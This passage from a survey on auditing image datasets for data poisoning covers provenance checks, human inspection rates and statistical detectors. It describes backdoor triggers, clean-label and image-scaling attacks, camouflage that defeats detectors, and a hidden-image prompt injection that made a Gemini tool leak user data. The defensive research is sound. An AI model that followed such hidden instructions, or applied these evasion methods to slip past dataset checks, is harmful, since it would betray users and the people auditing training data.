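Matching pixels can't reveal false labels. The paper compares the number of digits in each class but doesn't report a comparison of individual labels. Comparing the totals would have exposed the 600 digits relabelled as "1", since the training set would have had 600 too many ones. It would miss an attacker who swapped the labels of equal numbers of sevens and ones. The published code and data link each digit to its NIST record, so an auditor could check the labels one by one.

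Yadav and Bottou wanted to trace the writers and to use the 50,000 lost test digits to find out whether 25 years of experiments on the same 10,000 had made published results look too good. Because they weren't conducting a security audit, their distances cover only the training set. The evidence for the test set is weaker. A standard network trained on MNIST misclassified 0.82% of the original test digits and 0.81% of their reconstructions, a difference of about one digit in 10,000.

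The pair also tuned their steps to fit MNIST, so the reconstruction could reproduce a change someone had made to every image. It does reproduce a faint repeating pattern inside thick strokes, which they traced to a factor of 0.99 in the Lush code. They couldn't explain why MNIST has many more pixels with the value 128 than their version has. Neither oddity looks like poisoning. A pattern present in every image makes a poor trigger, because the training set has no unmarked images from which the model could learn the difference.

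If someone altered the NIST scans before MNIST's creators received them, the original MNIST images and their reconstructions would both contain the alteration. NIST released parts of its collection in 1990 and 1992, the combined collection in 1995 and a second edition in 2016. Anyone with an early copy could compare it with the current edition.

### CIFAR-10 and the Tiny Images collection

CIFAR-10's pictures come from Tiny Images, a collection of 79,302,017 pictures that researchers gathered by typing tens of thousands of nouns into search engines. Both datasets use 32×32 pixels, so there are no lost processing steps to reconstruct. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) searched Tiny Images for the nearest neighbour of every CIFAR-10 picture and found an exact duplicate each time. They did this to identify the noun behind each picture,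 so they could build a new test set with the same mix of nouns.

This check is stricter than the one on MNIST, because it would expose a change of a single level in a single pixel. It covers only changes made after the picture entered Tiny Images, and it doesn't cover the labels, which student annotators assigned. The search nouns allow a rough check on the labels. CIFAR-10's creators drew the candidates for each class from nouns for that kind of thing, so the airplanes include pictures found under "stealth_bomber" and "stealth_fighter". A picture found under "fire_truck" but labelled "frog" would need explaining. The nouns wouldn't expose a swap between two classes if the attacker picked pictures that the search engines had filed under the wrong noun, and Tiny Images has plenty of those.

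The main obstacle now is obtaining the source. MIT withdrew Tiny Images in 2020 over offensive content and asked people to delete all copies (The Next Web, 2020). Unofficial copies survive, including one that the file-sharing site Academic Torrents lists as *Tiny Images Dataset*, along with the original documentation by Fergus, Torralba and Freeman. The documentation describes a 57-gigabyte file that records the search engine, results page and thumbnail address for every picture. Few of those addresses are likely to work today, but the file could still show whether a group of suspicious pictures came from the same place.

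An auditor may not need the whole collection. The project page for the new test set, modestyachts' *CIFAR-10.1* (2018), has scripts that repeat the match in about 30 hours on a machine with a terabyte of memory. It also has the intermediate files, including the noun for each CIFAR-10 picture and all the Tiny Images pictures filed under those nouns. If these files are still online, the auditor could repeat the pixel comparison from them alone, but would have to trust the group that extracted them.

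Krizhevsky's official dataset page links to a file that gives the position in Tiny Images of each picture in CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with 100 classes, but has no such file for CIFAR-10. Later datasets made from Tiny Images have better records. Lu, Nott and colleagues' *CIFAR 10.2* includes every picture's position and noun in the dataset itself.

### ImageNet and Flickr

The standard 2012 release of ImageNet has no record of where its images came from. An earlier release, from autumn 2011, listed a web address and a class for each of 14,197,122 images, and many of the addresses lead to Flickr. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, used this list to find the text photographers wrote about their pictures. They kept the 642,147 Flickr images in the 2012 classes and used a duplicate-finding program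 to see which were in the 2012 training set. After they also removed profane text, 463,622 images remained.

An auditor can check an image's label against the photographer's title, description and tags. This text contains the name of the image's ImageNet class in 94% of cases, leaving 28,383 images where it doesn't. If someone had relabelled a photograph of a duck as "payphone", the image would probably be among these, because the photographer is unlikely to have mentioned payphones. One person could look through them all in about 40 hours, at five seconds each. Most would be there for reasons other than tampering, such as a photographer writing in another language or choosing a title that has little to do with what the picture shows.

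The match reveals less about the pixels, because programs that find duplicates usually tolerate small differences. They may well pair a photograph with a copy of itself that has a white square in the corner. Fang and colleagues had no reason to measure those differences. To measure them, an auditor would have to download the Flickr originals and reproduce any resizing or re-encoding that ImageNet's maintainers did, much as Yadav and Bottou had to do for MNIST.

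That leaves more than 700,000 training images with no published match. The 2011 list should include some of their addresses, but many of the pages will be gone. Flickr still has the originals that users haven't deleted, but *Public Domain 12M* (2024), which describes a newer image collection, reports that Flickr has restricted automated access even to openly licensed photographs.

YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million photos and videos from Flickr, shows how much source information dataset creators could record at the time. According to a copy of its documentation hosted by ApertureData, each entry includes the item's identifier and hash, the uploader's account, the dates it was taken and uploaded, the camera, and the addresses of both the page and the file. If 300 pictures with the same odd mark appeared in such a dataset, an auditor could check the account field to see whether they all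 came from one uploader.

### Web archives and early copies of link-based datasets

A link-based dataset's published list records where each image came from, but it is hard to find out what each address served when the maintainers visited it. Lakic, Rossetto and Bernstein (2023), in *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets*, checked 24 datasets with more than 270 million addresses in total and found that over 20% of the content was no longer available.

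Web archives keep dated copies that neither the dataset's maintainers nor the new owner of a lapsed domain controls, but they cover only part of the web. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) estimates that its Wayback Machine has rescued roughly 15% of web pages that would otherwise be dead. The share for dataset images may be quite different. If it were the same, the archive would hold the originals of about 45 out of 300 replaced images, enough to reveal a pattern. An attacker could avoid this by looking up each address in the archive first and choosing domains it had missed.

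The other possible source is a copy that somebody downloaded early. Carlini and colleagues had the original images of Conceptual Captions from 2018, so they could measure how many had changed by 2023. The original image files for LAION-400M weren't saved, but the CLIP representation of each image, computed when the dataset was made, survives. The group compared these with the representations of images they downloaded in April and August 2022, and counted an image as modified if the similarity was below 0.99, where 1 means identical. They counted 175 million modified images in April and 183 million in August, out of 408 million.

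The second count is only 8 million higher, although four more months had passed. Part of the first count may therefore come from differences in how the two groups processed the images. Representations are also a poor substitute for the files. They can show that an unrelated picture has replaced the original, but a small trigger might not lower the similarity enough for the image to be counted.

Several early copies are more useful than one. Suppose three laboratories downloaded a dataset, one in January, one in March and one in September, and a domain hosting some of the images changed hands in June. If the January and March copies of those images agree and the September copy differs, the change fits split-view poisoning, and the auditor has the earlier pictures to compare. If only the March copy differs, the fault more likely lies with that laboratory's download or storage. This comparison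 requires each laboratory to have fetched the images from the original websites, because three copies of one mirror would agree even if the person who made the mirror had tampered with it. Even copies from the original websites would all agree if the attacker had put the poisoned picture online before the maintainers collected it.

Laboratories seldom publish such copies, partly for copyright reasons, and two copies of the same dataset may contain different images. *Theia* (2026) describes a download of 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a link-based collection of pictures of disasters and accidents. Whenever a link was dead, the program replaced it with another from the 1.7 million remaining. It checked that each file had arrived complete, but a complete file may not be the picture the annotators labelled. Anyone who repeated the download later would find different links dead and get a different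 selection. To compare the two selections, an auditor would need the list of working addresses from each download.

Some newer datasets avoid the problem by storing the pictures themselves. *Public Domain 12M* can keep its own archive because its images are in the public domain, unlike most pictures in LAION's lists. It replaces any image that has to be removed with a similar one from about 25 million spares, so an auditor would still need a record of the replacements.

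### Content credentials and dataset descriptions

Two newer standards could make this tracing routine. The first comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The standard defines content credentials, which are records attached to an image file. A record can state which camera or program made the image and when, what edits followed, and which earlier images went into it. It also contains a hash of the image, and the camera or editing program signs the record, so an image edited without a new signed entry would no longer match its record.

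Credentials are of little use unless they are attached from the beginning. Nobody can now sign the NIST scans as they were in 1992, and a signature added to MNIST today would authenticate only today's file. Most pictures on the web have no credentials, so their absence isn't suspicious. Many websites also strip credentials when they re-encode uploaded pictures, and img2dataset's usual resizing would break the link between the credentials and the image. Maintainers would therefore have to check the credentials as each picture arrived and save the original file.

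The second standard, Croissant, describes whole datasets. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released it in 2024. A Croissant description is a small file that software can read. It lists the dataset's name, version, licence and creators, gives the location and hash of each file, and explains how the files fit together. An extension adds fields for how people collected and labelled the data. A download tool can use the description to fetch the right version and check it automatically. For a link-based dataset, however, the hash may cover only the list of links, not the images.

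Someone could write such a description for an old dataset, but only from what people still know about it. Cech, Wegen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Standardness Clouds Meaning* that the recent advice on documenting data came too late for the standard datasets, and that researchers rarely examine these datasets before using them. They looked at 15 papers that used 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of messages from online discussion groups. The collection exists in three versions, and seven of the papers didn't make clear which one they used. Even for MNIST, papers often credit the wrong publication as its origin.

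A complete and accurate record still doesn't show that an image is harmless. Suppose someone puts stickers on real stop signs, photographs them with a camera that digitally signs its pictures, and posts them with captions about speed limits. The credentials would be valid and the archived copies would match, but a model could still learn to associate the stickers with speed limits. Once an auditor had noticed the stickers, the record could help by showing that all the pictures came from the same camera or account.

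## Looking at the images: sampling and human inspection

Somebody has to look at the photographs to notice the stickers on those stop signs. An auditor can do this with any dataset because it requires no hashes or source records. Its success depends on how many images a person can review and whether the altered ones look wrong.

### How many images to view

Suppose an attacker has altered a share p of the images, and an auditor views n images chosen at random. Each one is unaltered with probability 1 − p, so the chance of seeing only unaltered images is

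(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

For a 95% chance of meeting at least one altered image, this has to fall to 0.05. That happens when pn equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the auditor needs to view about

n ≈ 3/p

images. In other words, the sample has to be large enough to contain three altered images on average. If the viewer recognises an altered image only with probability d, each view succeeds with probability pd instead of p, and the number rises to 3/(pd).

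The table applies this to four cases, at ten seconds per image.

| Dataset | Altered images | d | Images to view | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600 of 60,000 | 1 | 300 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet | 128 of 1.28 million | 1 | 30,000 | 83 |
| ImageNet | 128 of 1.28 million | 0.2 | 148,000 | 411 |
| LAION-400M | 1,000 of 408 million | 1 | 1.22 million | 3,400 |

One person could find a white square in MNIST within an hour. ImageNet at a poisoning rate of 0.01% would take two working weeks if the altered images were obvious, and ten if the viewer recognised one in five. LAION-400M would take more than a year and a half. (For the third row the formula gives 150,000. The exact figure is slightly lower because the auditor never views the same image twice.)

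The 3/p shortcut for sample size fails when only a handful of images are altered. For the attack that needs two poisoned images in CIFAR-10, it gives 75,000, which is more than the whole training set. An exact calculation gives about 39,000 of the 50,000 images.

The sample also has to be random. ImageNet's training files are sorted by class, so the first 30,000 cover only about 23 of the 1,000 classes. An attacker planting a backdoor will often put all the altered images in one class, where 128 of them would make up roughly a tenth of the pictures. About 30 images from that class would be enough, but the auditor doesn't know which class it is, and taking 30 from each of the 1,000 classes means inspecting 30,000 images again.

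Suppose a fraction p of the images have been tampered with, and the auditor recognises a tampered image with probability d. If they view 300 images and recognise none as tampered, they can be 95% confident that pd is below 1%. They can turn this into a limit on p only if they have some idea of d. If nobody can see the trigger, d is zero, and a clean-looking sample of any size is no evidence that the trigger is absent.

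### After the first find

Finding one altered image doesn't reveal the others. On average, a sample of 30,000 ImageNet images would contain three of the 128 altered images, leaving 125 in the rest of the dataset. To find them all by eye, the auditor would have to view every image, which would take about 3,600 hours.

A single odd image may also be an accident, but two with the same mark and the same wrong label are much more suspicious. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least two of the 128, the auditor would need to view about 47,000 images, which would take 130 hours.

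Finding one tampered image can make the others easy to find. If the trigger is a white square that always covers the same nine pixels, a short program can list every image that has one. In the LAION-400M experiment, one picture replaced 1,000 others for each target, so an auditor who found it could search for copies. This is harder when the trigger looks different in every image, but the auditor can still check what else came from the same website or uploader, or use a statistical detector to rank the images before inspecting more.

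### What people notice

Researchers who design triggers often test them on people. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) took 25 photographs of traffic signs, made an altered copy of each, and asked 40 people whether each of the 50 images was genuine. They did this for five kinds of trigger, first explaining to the participants how each one worked. Their own trigger shifts the existing pixels slightly in a smooth pattern, as if the photograph were printed on rubber and stretched, without adding anything to the picture.

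Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, ran a similar test with 40 people and 20 images per trigger. In both tests half the images were altered, so someone guessing would be wrong about 50% of the time. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Trigger | Nguyen and Tran | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
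| Faint stripes across the picture | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Second picture blended in | 5.7% | 1.9% |
| Small patch | 7.4% | not tested |
| Fake reflection | 7.7% | not tested |
| Coarser colours | not tested | 21.4% |
| Hidden message in the pixels | not tested | 34.3% |
| Warping | 28.0% | 35.4% |
| Inserted object | not tested | 51.3% |

People are good at spotting things added to a photograph, such as stripes, patches and faint second images, but worse at noticing that parts of it have been shifted. Participants in the traffic-sign test took 38.6% of the warped images for genuine. The warped images they caught had small flaws, such as a slightly misshapen round sign.

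Even when an inserted object looks real, a wrong label can reveal the tampering. Wang and colleagues used an image generator to add a harness to photographs of dogs, then asked people to tell these from photographs of dogs wearing real harnesses. People did no better than guessing. But the attack also labels every altered picture "Maltese dog", and anyone who knows that a Maltese is small and white would question that label on a big black dog. The attack experiments used a poisoning rate of 5%, so a random sample of about 60 images would probably include at least one altered picture.

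Clean-label poisoning removes this clue, and the most recent test suggests that people inspecting the images may then see no sign of tampering. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied small datasets that developers enlarge with images generated by Stable Diffusion. The paper's attack, InvLBA, makes a fixed change to the generator's internal numbers partway through generating an image, and the remaining steps smooth over the visible traces. On a reduced version of CIFAR-10, it succeeded 98.27% of the time with roughly 2% of the training images altered.

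For the human test, Xiang and colleagues told 20 participants what triggers usually look like and showed them groups of five images, with one altered image in each group. There were 200 groups from each of three datasets. The participants picked the wrong image 80.22% of the time, and guessing would give an error rate of 80%.

A viewer who is guessing flags clean images as often as altered ones, so the remaining 20% shouldn't be read as a d of 0.2. Those flags contain no information, and a larger sample wouldn't help. The result may not carry over to ordinary photographs. Xiang and colleagues point out that generated pictures have small flaws of their own, which make a trigger harder to pick out.

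A trigger can also be an ordinary feature, such as a facial expression. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, attacked models that tell real faces from computer-generated ones. One of their triggers was an unusually broad smile, which they applied to generated faces labelled as real. Their attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time with less than 3% of the data altered, and they report that people noticed these triggers less than patches or noise. A viewer could easily see the smile but would have no reason to suspect it.

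These numbers probably overstate how well people would do on a real dataset. Where the papers describe the human test in detail, between a fifth and half of the images were altered, and participants knew what kind of change to expect. In the ImageNet example, only one image in 10,000 is altered, so false alarms become a serious problem. Nguyen and Tran's participants wrongly flagged 6.1% of the genuine images when looking for a patch. At that rate, someone viewing 30,000 images would flag about 1,800 clean ones along with the three altered ones. People who knew that altered images were rare would presumably flag fewer clean images, but they would also miss more of the altered ones.

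### Pictures that change when a program shrinks them

Even careful inspection of an image file may not show what the model receives. Most vision models accept images of one fixed size, often 224×224 pixels, so the training program first shrinks anything larger. An attacker can prepare an image that turns into a different one when shrunk. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) gives the example of a photograph of sheep that becomes a picture of a wolf.

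Image-scaling attacks work because many shrinking methods ignore most of the pixels. A program that reduces a 1,120×1,120 picture to 224×224 by keeping every fifth pixel in each direction reads only one pixel in 25. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls the whole small picture and leaves 96% of the large one unchanged. A person looking at the large picture sees faint noise at most.

More generally, the attacker starts with a harmless picture S and a picture T that they want the model to receive, and looks for the smallest change Δ that does the job:

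minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

The constraint means that no pixel of the shrunken picture may differ from T by more than a small amount ε.

Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used image scaling to hide poisoning. They enlarged CIFAR-10's pictures to 256×256, hid a black square in some of them that appeared only when the program shrank them back to 32×32, and gave the altered pictures the target label. With 5% of the training images altered, the backdoor worked almost every time, as it did when the square was visible. They also hid a clean-label attack, in which a faint dog appears in pictures of cats after shrinking. At full size, the hidden square left some odd noise in the corner of the image, which they thought a quick check would probably miss.

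The attack works only if the attacker knows the shrinking method and target size the victim will use. MNIST and CIFAR-10 images normally reach the model at their stored size, so there is no shrinking step to exploit. For larger pictures, the risk depends heavily on the software. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, list three standard methods as vulnerable in both OpenCV and TensorFlow, but only the crudest one in Pillow, the library that PyTorch uses. Many people also crop ImageNet pictures at random before shrinking them, which should spoil the attack by changing which pixels the program reads.

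A method called area scaling prevents the attack because it averages all the pixels. But it only protects the person who uses it, since the altered file stays in the dataset and nobody learns that it is there.

An auditor can find such files by looking for peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum, which describes the picture as a sum of waves. The peaks appear at predictable places because the changed pixels sit at regular intervals. Quiring and colleagues tested this on 585 altered images for each shrinking method and 585 clean ImageNet photographs, using half of each set to choose a threshold. When the attack replaced the whole picture, their best method found every case with no false positives.

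Small hidden triggers were harder to detect. On an even mix of clean and altered images, the best method classified 89.81% correctly with a false positive rate of 1.07%, which implies it caught about 81% of the altered ones. In ImageNet with 128 such images, it would flag about 100 of them and 13,700 clean ones. A person could view shrunken versions of the flagged images in 38 hours, less than half the time needed for the random sample, and would see most of the altered images instead of two or three.

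Quiring and colleagues also combined several methods by majority vote. With three or four methods, they caught 70% to 73% of the small triggers with no false positives. However, only about 290 clean images were left for testing, so by the 3/p rule this shows only that the false positive rate is probably below 1%. An attacker who knows about the frequency check can evade it, although methods that compare the pixels directly were harder to evade.

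The simplest precaution is to look at the images the model receives. The auditor runs the training program's own loading code, saves the images it produces, and inspects them. For a public dataset, the auditor has to check several image sizes, because different users train different models. Quiring and Rieck mention two well-known models, VGG19 and InceptionV3, which take images of 224×224 and 299×299 pixels respectively. An image that shows a trigger when scaled to one size may look harmless at the other.

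Developers were still overlooking this step in 2025. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits describes using the same trick against Google's Gemini command-line tool, Google Assistant and other products. The images hid instructions that the user couldn't see at full size, and following them made the Gemini tool leak the user's data. The attack targeted finished products rather than training data, but the remedy is similar. According to CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data*, Trail of Bits advises developers to show users the picture that the model will receive.

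### Automated inspection

Software can scan every image in a dataset, so the auditor no longer has to rely on a sample. Its usefulness then depends on how often it detects altered images and how often it flags clean ones. Even a false positive rate of 1% would leave people with nearly 13,000 clean images to check in ImageNet and about four million in LAION-400M.

A model can compare each picture with its label. *VDC* (2023) describes a system that writes questions about an image, puts them to a model that can handle both pictures and text, and checks whether the answers fit the label. This could catch the big black dog labelled "Maltese dog". It also catches honest labelling mistakes, and it has no mismatch to find in a clean-label attack, where the pictures fit their labels.

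A newer test shows how easily forensics software can miss small edits. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to change one thing in a photograph, such as an object's colour or the words on a sign. The edits were meant to mislead chatbots that look up pictures to answer questions. They ran 180 of the edited pictures through TruFor, a forensics program that searches for traces of editing, and it flagged seven of them (3.89%). The average score was 0.11, far below the program's threshold of 0.5.

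They also had GPT-5.4 write a caption for each picture and used other models to check the captions for false or malicious content. This stopped 22.78% of the pictures. The figure is probably low because a model asked for a caption concentrates on the main subject. The model they examined paid attention to the whole bird when asked to describe a photograph of a rooster, but focused on the feet when asked how many toes a rooster has. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger doesn't know which specific question would direct the model to it.

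Forensics programs also check for any editing, not specifically poisoning. Harmless edits are so common online that a more sensitive program might flag a large part of a web dataset.

The size of the picture matters for models too. *SemVink* (2025) reports that models miss figures hidden in optical illusions at full resolution but recognise them in much smaller copies, apparently because fine background detail interferes. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) describes pictures made to exploit this. It counts an attack as successful if a model leaves the hidden content out of its description of the 512×512 picture but includes it when describing a 64×64 copy, though the paper doesn't claim that people would miss the content at full size. An automated inspector should therefore check each picture at several sizes, including the one used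 for training.

None of these 2025 and 2026 tests measured how often a current model finds a trigger in a poisoned training set, so it is hard to say how much better the newest models would do. But attackers can use the same models. Wang and colleagues used one to check whether the harness was present in each altered picture and whether the harness suited the background, and they regenerated or discarded the pictures that failed. An auditor who later asked a similar model similar questions would be repeating a test that the altered pictures had already passed.

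## Detectors tested on deliberately poisoned datasets

Statistical detectors score how unusual each image is compared with the rest of the dataset, whereas a person or a forensics program judges images one at a time. The scores usually come from the representations of a model trained on that dataset. These detectors can sometimes find a trigger that people can't see, because the model has to learn the trigger for the backdoor to work.

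### How researchers test a detector

Most tests follow the same design. Researchers take a dataset they assume to be clean, such as CIFAR-10 or Conceptual Captions, alter some of the images and record which ones. They train a model on the altered dataset and check that the attack works. Then they run the detector on every training image and compare its scores with their record. Many also delete the highest-scoring images and train a new model on the rest to see whether the backdoor is gone.

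If the detector flags every image that scores above a cutoff, the researchers can report what share of the altered images it caught and what share of the clean ones it wrongly flagged. They often prefer the area under the curve (AUC), which needs no cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random scores give an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

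Nobody has verified that the datasets used in these tests were clean before researchers poisoned them. If CIFAR-10 already contained someone else's poisoned images and a detector flagged them, the researchers would count them as false positives. The researchers also choose the attacks, so a detector that does well in these tests may miss an attack that works differently.

### Spectral signatures

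One of the oldest detectors comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It handles one class at a time and gives each image the score

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

where R(xᵢ) is the image's representation, R̄ is the average representation in its class, and v is the direction in which the representations in that class vary most.

Suppose the "bird" class contains 5,000 birds and 500 airplanes, each airplane with one grey pixel added. The model can only learn to label these airplanes as birds by reacting strongly to the grey pixel. That reaction becomes the largest difference within the class, so v points roughly from the birds towards the marked airplanes, and the airplanes get the highest scores. The auditor deletes the top-scoring images and trains a new model on the rest.

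Tran and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 images with small marks as triggers to one class. When they added 500, at most seven remained after the method deleted suspect images in any test of their main type of model. When they added 250, usually only a few remained, but the worst case left 57. The backdoor in that case had worked only 74% of the time, probably because the model had learned a weaker reaction to the trigger. After retraining, the triggers worked hardly more often than on a model trained on clean data. The same calculation failed on raw pixels because ordinary pictures differ from each other far more than a small mark changes them.

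The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let ε be the altered share of the class, and suppose that neither the clean nor the altered group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The scores then separate the two groups almost completely if their average representations, μ₁ and μ₂, are far enough apart:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The formula requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the images are altered, and about 55σ apart when ten of 5,000 are. The method can still work at shorter distances, but the difference shows why a small number of altered images is harder to find.

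A practical drawback is that the auditor has to guess how many altered images each class could contain. The method then deletes one and a half times that number from every class, whatever the scores are. A guess of 500 per class means deleting 7,500 images from CIFAR-10, even if nobody has tampered with it.

### Activation clustering and attacks that blend in

Activation clustering also works on one class at a time. It splits the representations into two groups and checks whether the groups look like separate populations. If they do, the auditor deletes the suspicious group. Otherwise, the auditor keeps the whole class, so a clean dataset can pass through without losing any images.

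Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, compared both methods with two newer ones, SCAn and SPECTRE, which also look for a separate group within a class. They altered 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 0.3%, using six existing attacks and two of their own. The table shows the share of altered images each detector found, averaged over three runs. The last column shows how much of an unpoisoned training set each detector deleted.

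| Detector | Six existing attacks | New attack, blended trigger | New attack, patches | Deleted from unpoisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8–98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 6.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Activation clustering found about a third of the altered images for three of the existing attacks. These figures are averages over three runs, so it may have found nearly all of the altered images in one run and none in the other two. An auditor who ran it only once couldn't tell whether it had caught nearly all of them or missed them all.

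Qi and colleagues designed two new attacks that defeated all four detectors, although the attacker controlled only the training data. The attacks kept the model from relying on the trigger alone, which made its representations of altered and clean images overlap. The backdoors still worked 76.5% and 97.5% of the time.

This camouflage became much less effective when the researchers altered 1,000 images, because the model then learned a strong reaction to the trigger anyway. Even with 150 altered images, the two groups didn't overlap completely. The researchers could still see a difference when they drew the best dividing line using their record of which images they had altered, but an auditor wouldn't have that record.

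### Local outlier scores

Conceptual Captions has no classes, so an auditor can't look for a separate group within each one. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, instead checked how isolated each picture's representation is. They trained a CLIP model on the suspect data, drew random batches of 2,048 pairs, and found each picture's k nearest neighbours among the pictures and captions in its batch. One of their scores, the simplified local outlier factor, is

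SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ d(q)/d(o)

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o of the picture q, and d is the distance from an item to its own k-th nearest neighbour. They set k to 16. A picture in a crowded area has about as much space around it as its neighbours do, so it scores close to 1. If its 16th neighbour is at a distance of 0.9 while each neighbour's own 16th is at 0.6, it scores 1.5.

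This method finds poisoned images even though they all contain the same trigger and so have similar representations, because it compares images within small batches. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 poisoned pairs on average. A poisoned image is therefore usually the only one in its batch, and its nearest neighbours are clean images some distance away.

A small k can fail when there are many altered pairs. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a batch contains about 200 of them, and they become each other's neighbours. The AUC for a patch trigger then fell to 63%, but raising k to 256 brought it back to 99.99%. Because an auditor doesn't know the poisoning rate in advance, a large k seems the safer choice, as it also worked well at low rates.

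### Results on Conceptual Captions

Many of the dataset's links were dead, so Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million of its 3.3 million image-caption pairs. Most of their attacks were meant to make CLIP classify images as "banana". The researchers altered 0.01% of the pairs (about 230) where that was enough, and up to 0.1% (about 2,300) otherwise. For the clean-label attack, they added a patch only to images whose captions already mentioned bananas.

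They trained two kinds of image model. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of a picture. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into squares and compares them all with each other. The table gives the results for SLOF, including the false positive rate at the cutoff that catches 95% of the altered pairs.

| Attack | Share altered | AUC, ResNet-50 | False positives, ResNet-50 | AUC, ViT | False positives, ViT |
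|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white patch | 0.01% (ViT: 0.1%) | 99.86% | 0.25% | 96.42% | 22.91% |
| Same patch, clean-label | 0.07% | 97.10% | 11.23% | 71.48% | 79.08% |
| Colour filter | 0.1% | 99.61% | 0.27% | 97.71% | 12.77% |
| Warping | 0.1% | 99.85% | 0.30% | 96.59% | 22.06% |
| Second picture blended in | 0.1% | 99.88% | 0.03% | 88.43% | 62.72% |
| Faint stripes | 0.1% | 99.69% | 0.04% | 97.33% | 13.00% |
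| Three triggers, one target | 0.1% | 99.66% | 0.21% | 96.59% | 21.60% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 98.74% | 4.36% | 86.16% | 56.07% |
| One chosen picture, no trigger | 0.01% | 99.96% | 0.06% | 98.51% | 5.72% |

Warping was one of the triggers that people most often missed, yet SLOF detected it almost perfectly with a ResNet-50. SLOF did worst on the clean-label attack with a ViT, where two related scores also had AUCs of only about 70%. That attack worked 19% of the time, so the ViT had learned little about the trigger that a detector could find. A weak backdoor doesn't explain all of the poor ViT results, though, because the blended trigger worked 95.8% of the time and SLOF's AUC was still only 88.43%. The plain distance to the 16th neighbour did much better on that trigger, with an AUC of 99.68%.

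An auditor can choose which model to train, so Huang and colleagues suggest finding the altered images with a ResNet-50, whatever model the cleaned dataset is for. Training took about 100 GPU-hours per attack on high-end GPUs, and scoring then took 15 minutes on four of them.

They also retrained the ResNet-50 after deleting the 10% of pairs with the highest scores on a refined version of SLOF. The attacks then worked less than 1% of the time, except for the colour filter (9.6%) and the three triggers with several targets (15%). For the patch trigger, deleting 1% of pairs was enough. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures changed by no more than one percentage point, though it was only about 17% to begin with.

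Retraining on the remaining 90% is a good defence for someone who only wants a safe model. But it means deleting about 230,000 pairs to remove as few as 230, and an auditor could do this without finding out whether the dataset had been attacked. Some of the deleted pairs were useless anyway, such as pictures showing only the words "this image is no longer available".

The group tested the detector against one attacker who knew about it, controlled the training, and tried to make the altered pictures score low, but the detector's AUC rose to 100%. The test doesn't cover an attacker who controls only the data and uses camouflage like that of Qi and colleagues.

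### TraceGuard and other recent filters

Training a model on suspect data takes a lot of computation, so some newer filters use existing public models instead. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a small group of altered pairs can change a model only if they all push it in the same direction. An attacker may be able to make each pair look normal on its own, but the group should still leave a pattern in the dataset.

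TraceGuard looks for such patterns with six measurements. Some check whether a picture's neighbours, the pictures most similar to it, also have similar captions, and whether captions similar to its own belong to similar pictures. Others look for phrases that many captions share, and test whether a caption would fit its picture's neighbours better without a given phrase. The program ranks all the picture-caption pairs in several ways, looks for pairs near the top of several rankings, and uses the data to set how many to delete.

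In tests of 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the altered examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. VDC, the system that questions a model about each picture and its label, removed 46.9% of the altered examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. A filter listed as Detect-CLIP, apparently the method of Huang and colleagues, removed only 7.4% of the altered examples, and 4.8% when the trigger was a simple patch. This seems inconsistent with an AUC of 99.86%. The difference may be because Li and colleagues filter the data before training any model on it. A public model that was not trained on the trigger has no distinctive response to it, so the altered pictures may not stand out.

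Li and colleagues report several weaknesses in their own method:

- TraceGuard deleted 5–10% of datasets from a single source and 20% of a mixed one, although none of them contained poisoned examples.
- It missed the altered pairs at all four poisoning rates below 5% that they tried for an attack called BadCLIP++.
- For another attack, an attacker who alternated between two wordings cut its detection rate to 12.7%.

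The low-rate failures matter most for web datasets, where 0.01% can be enough for an attack.

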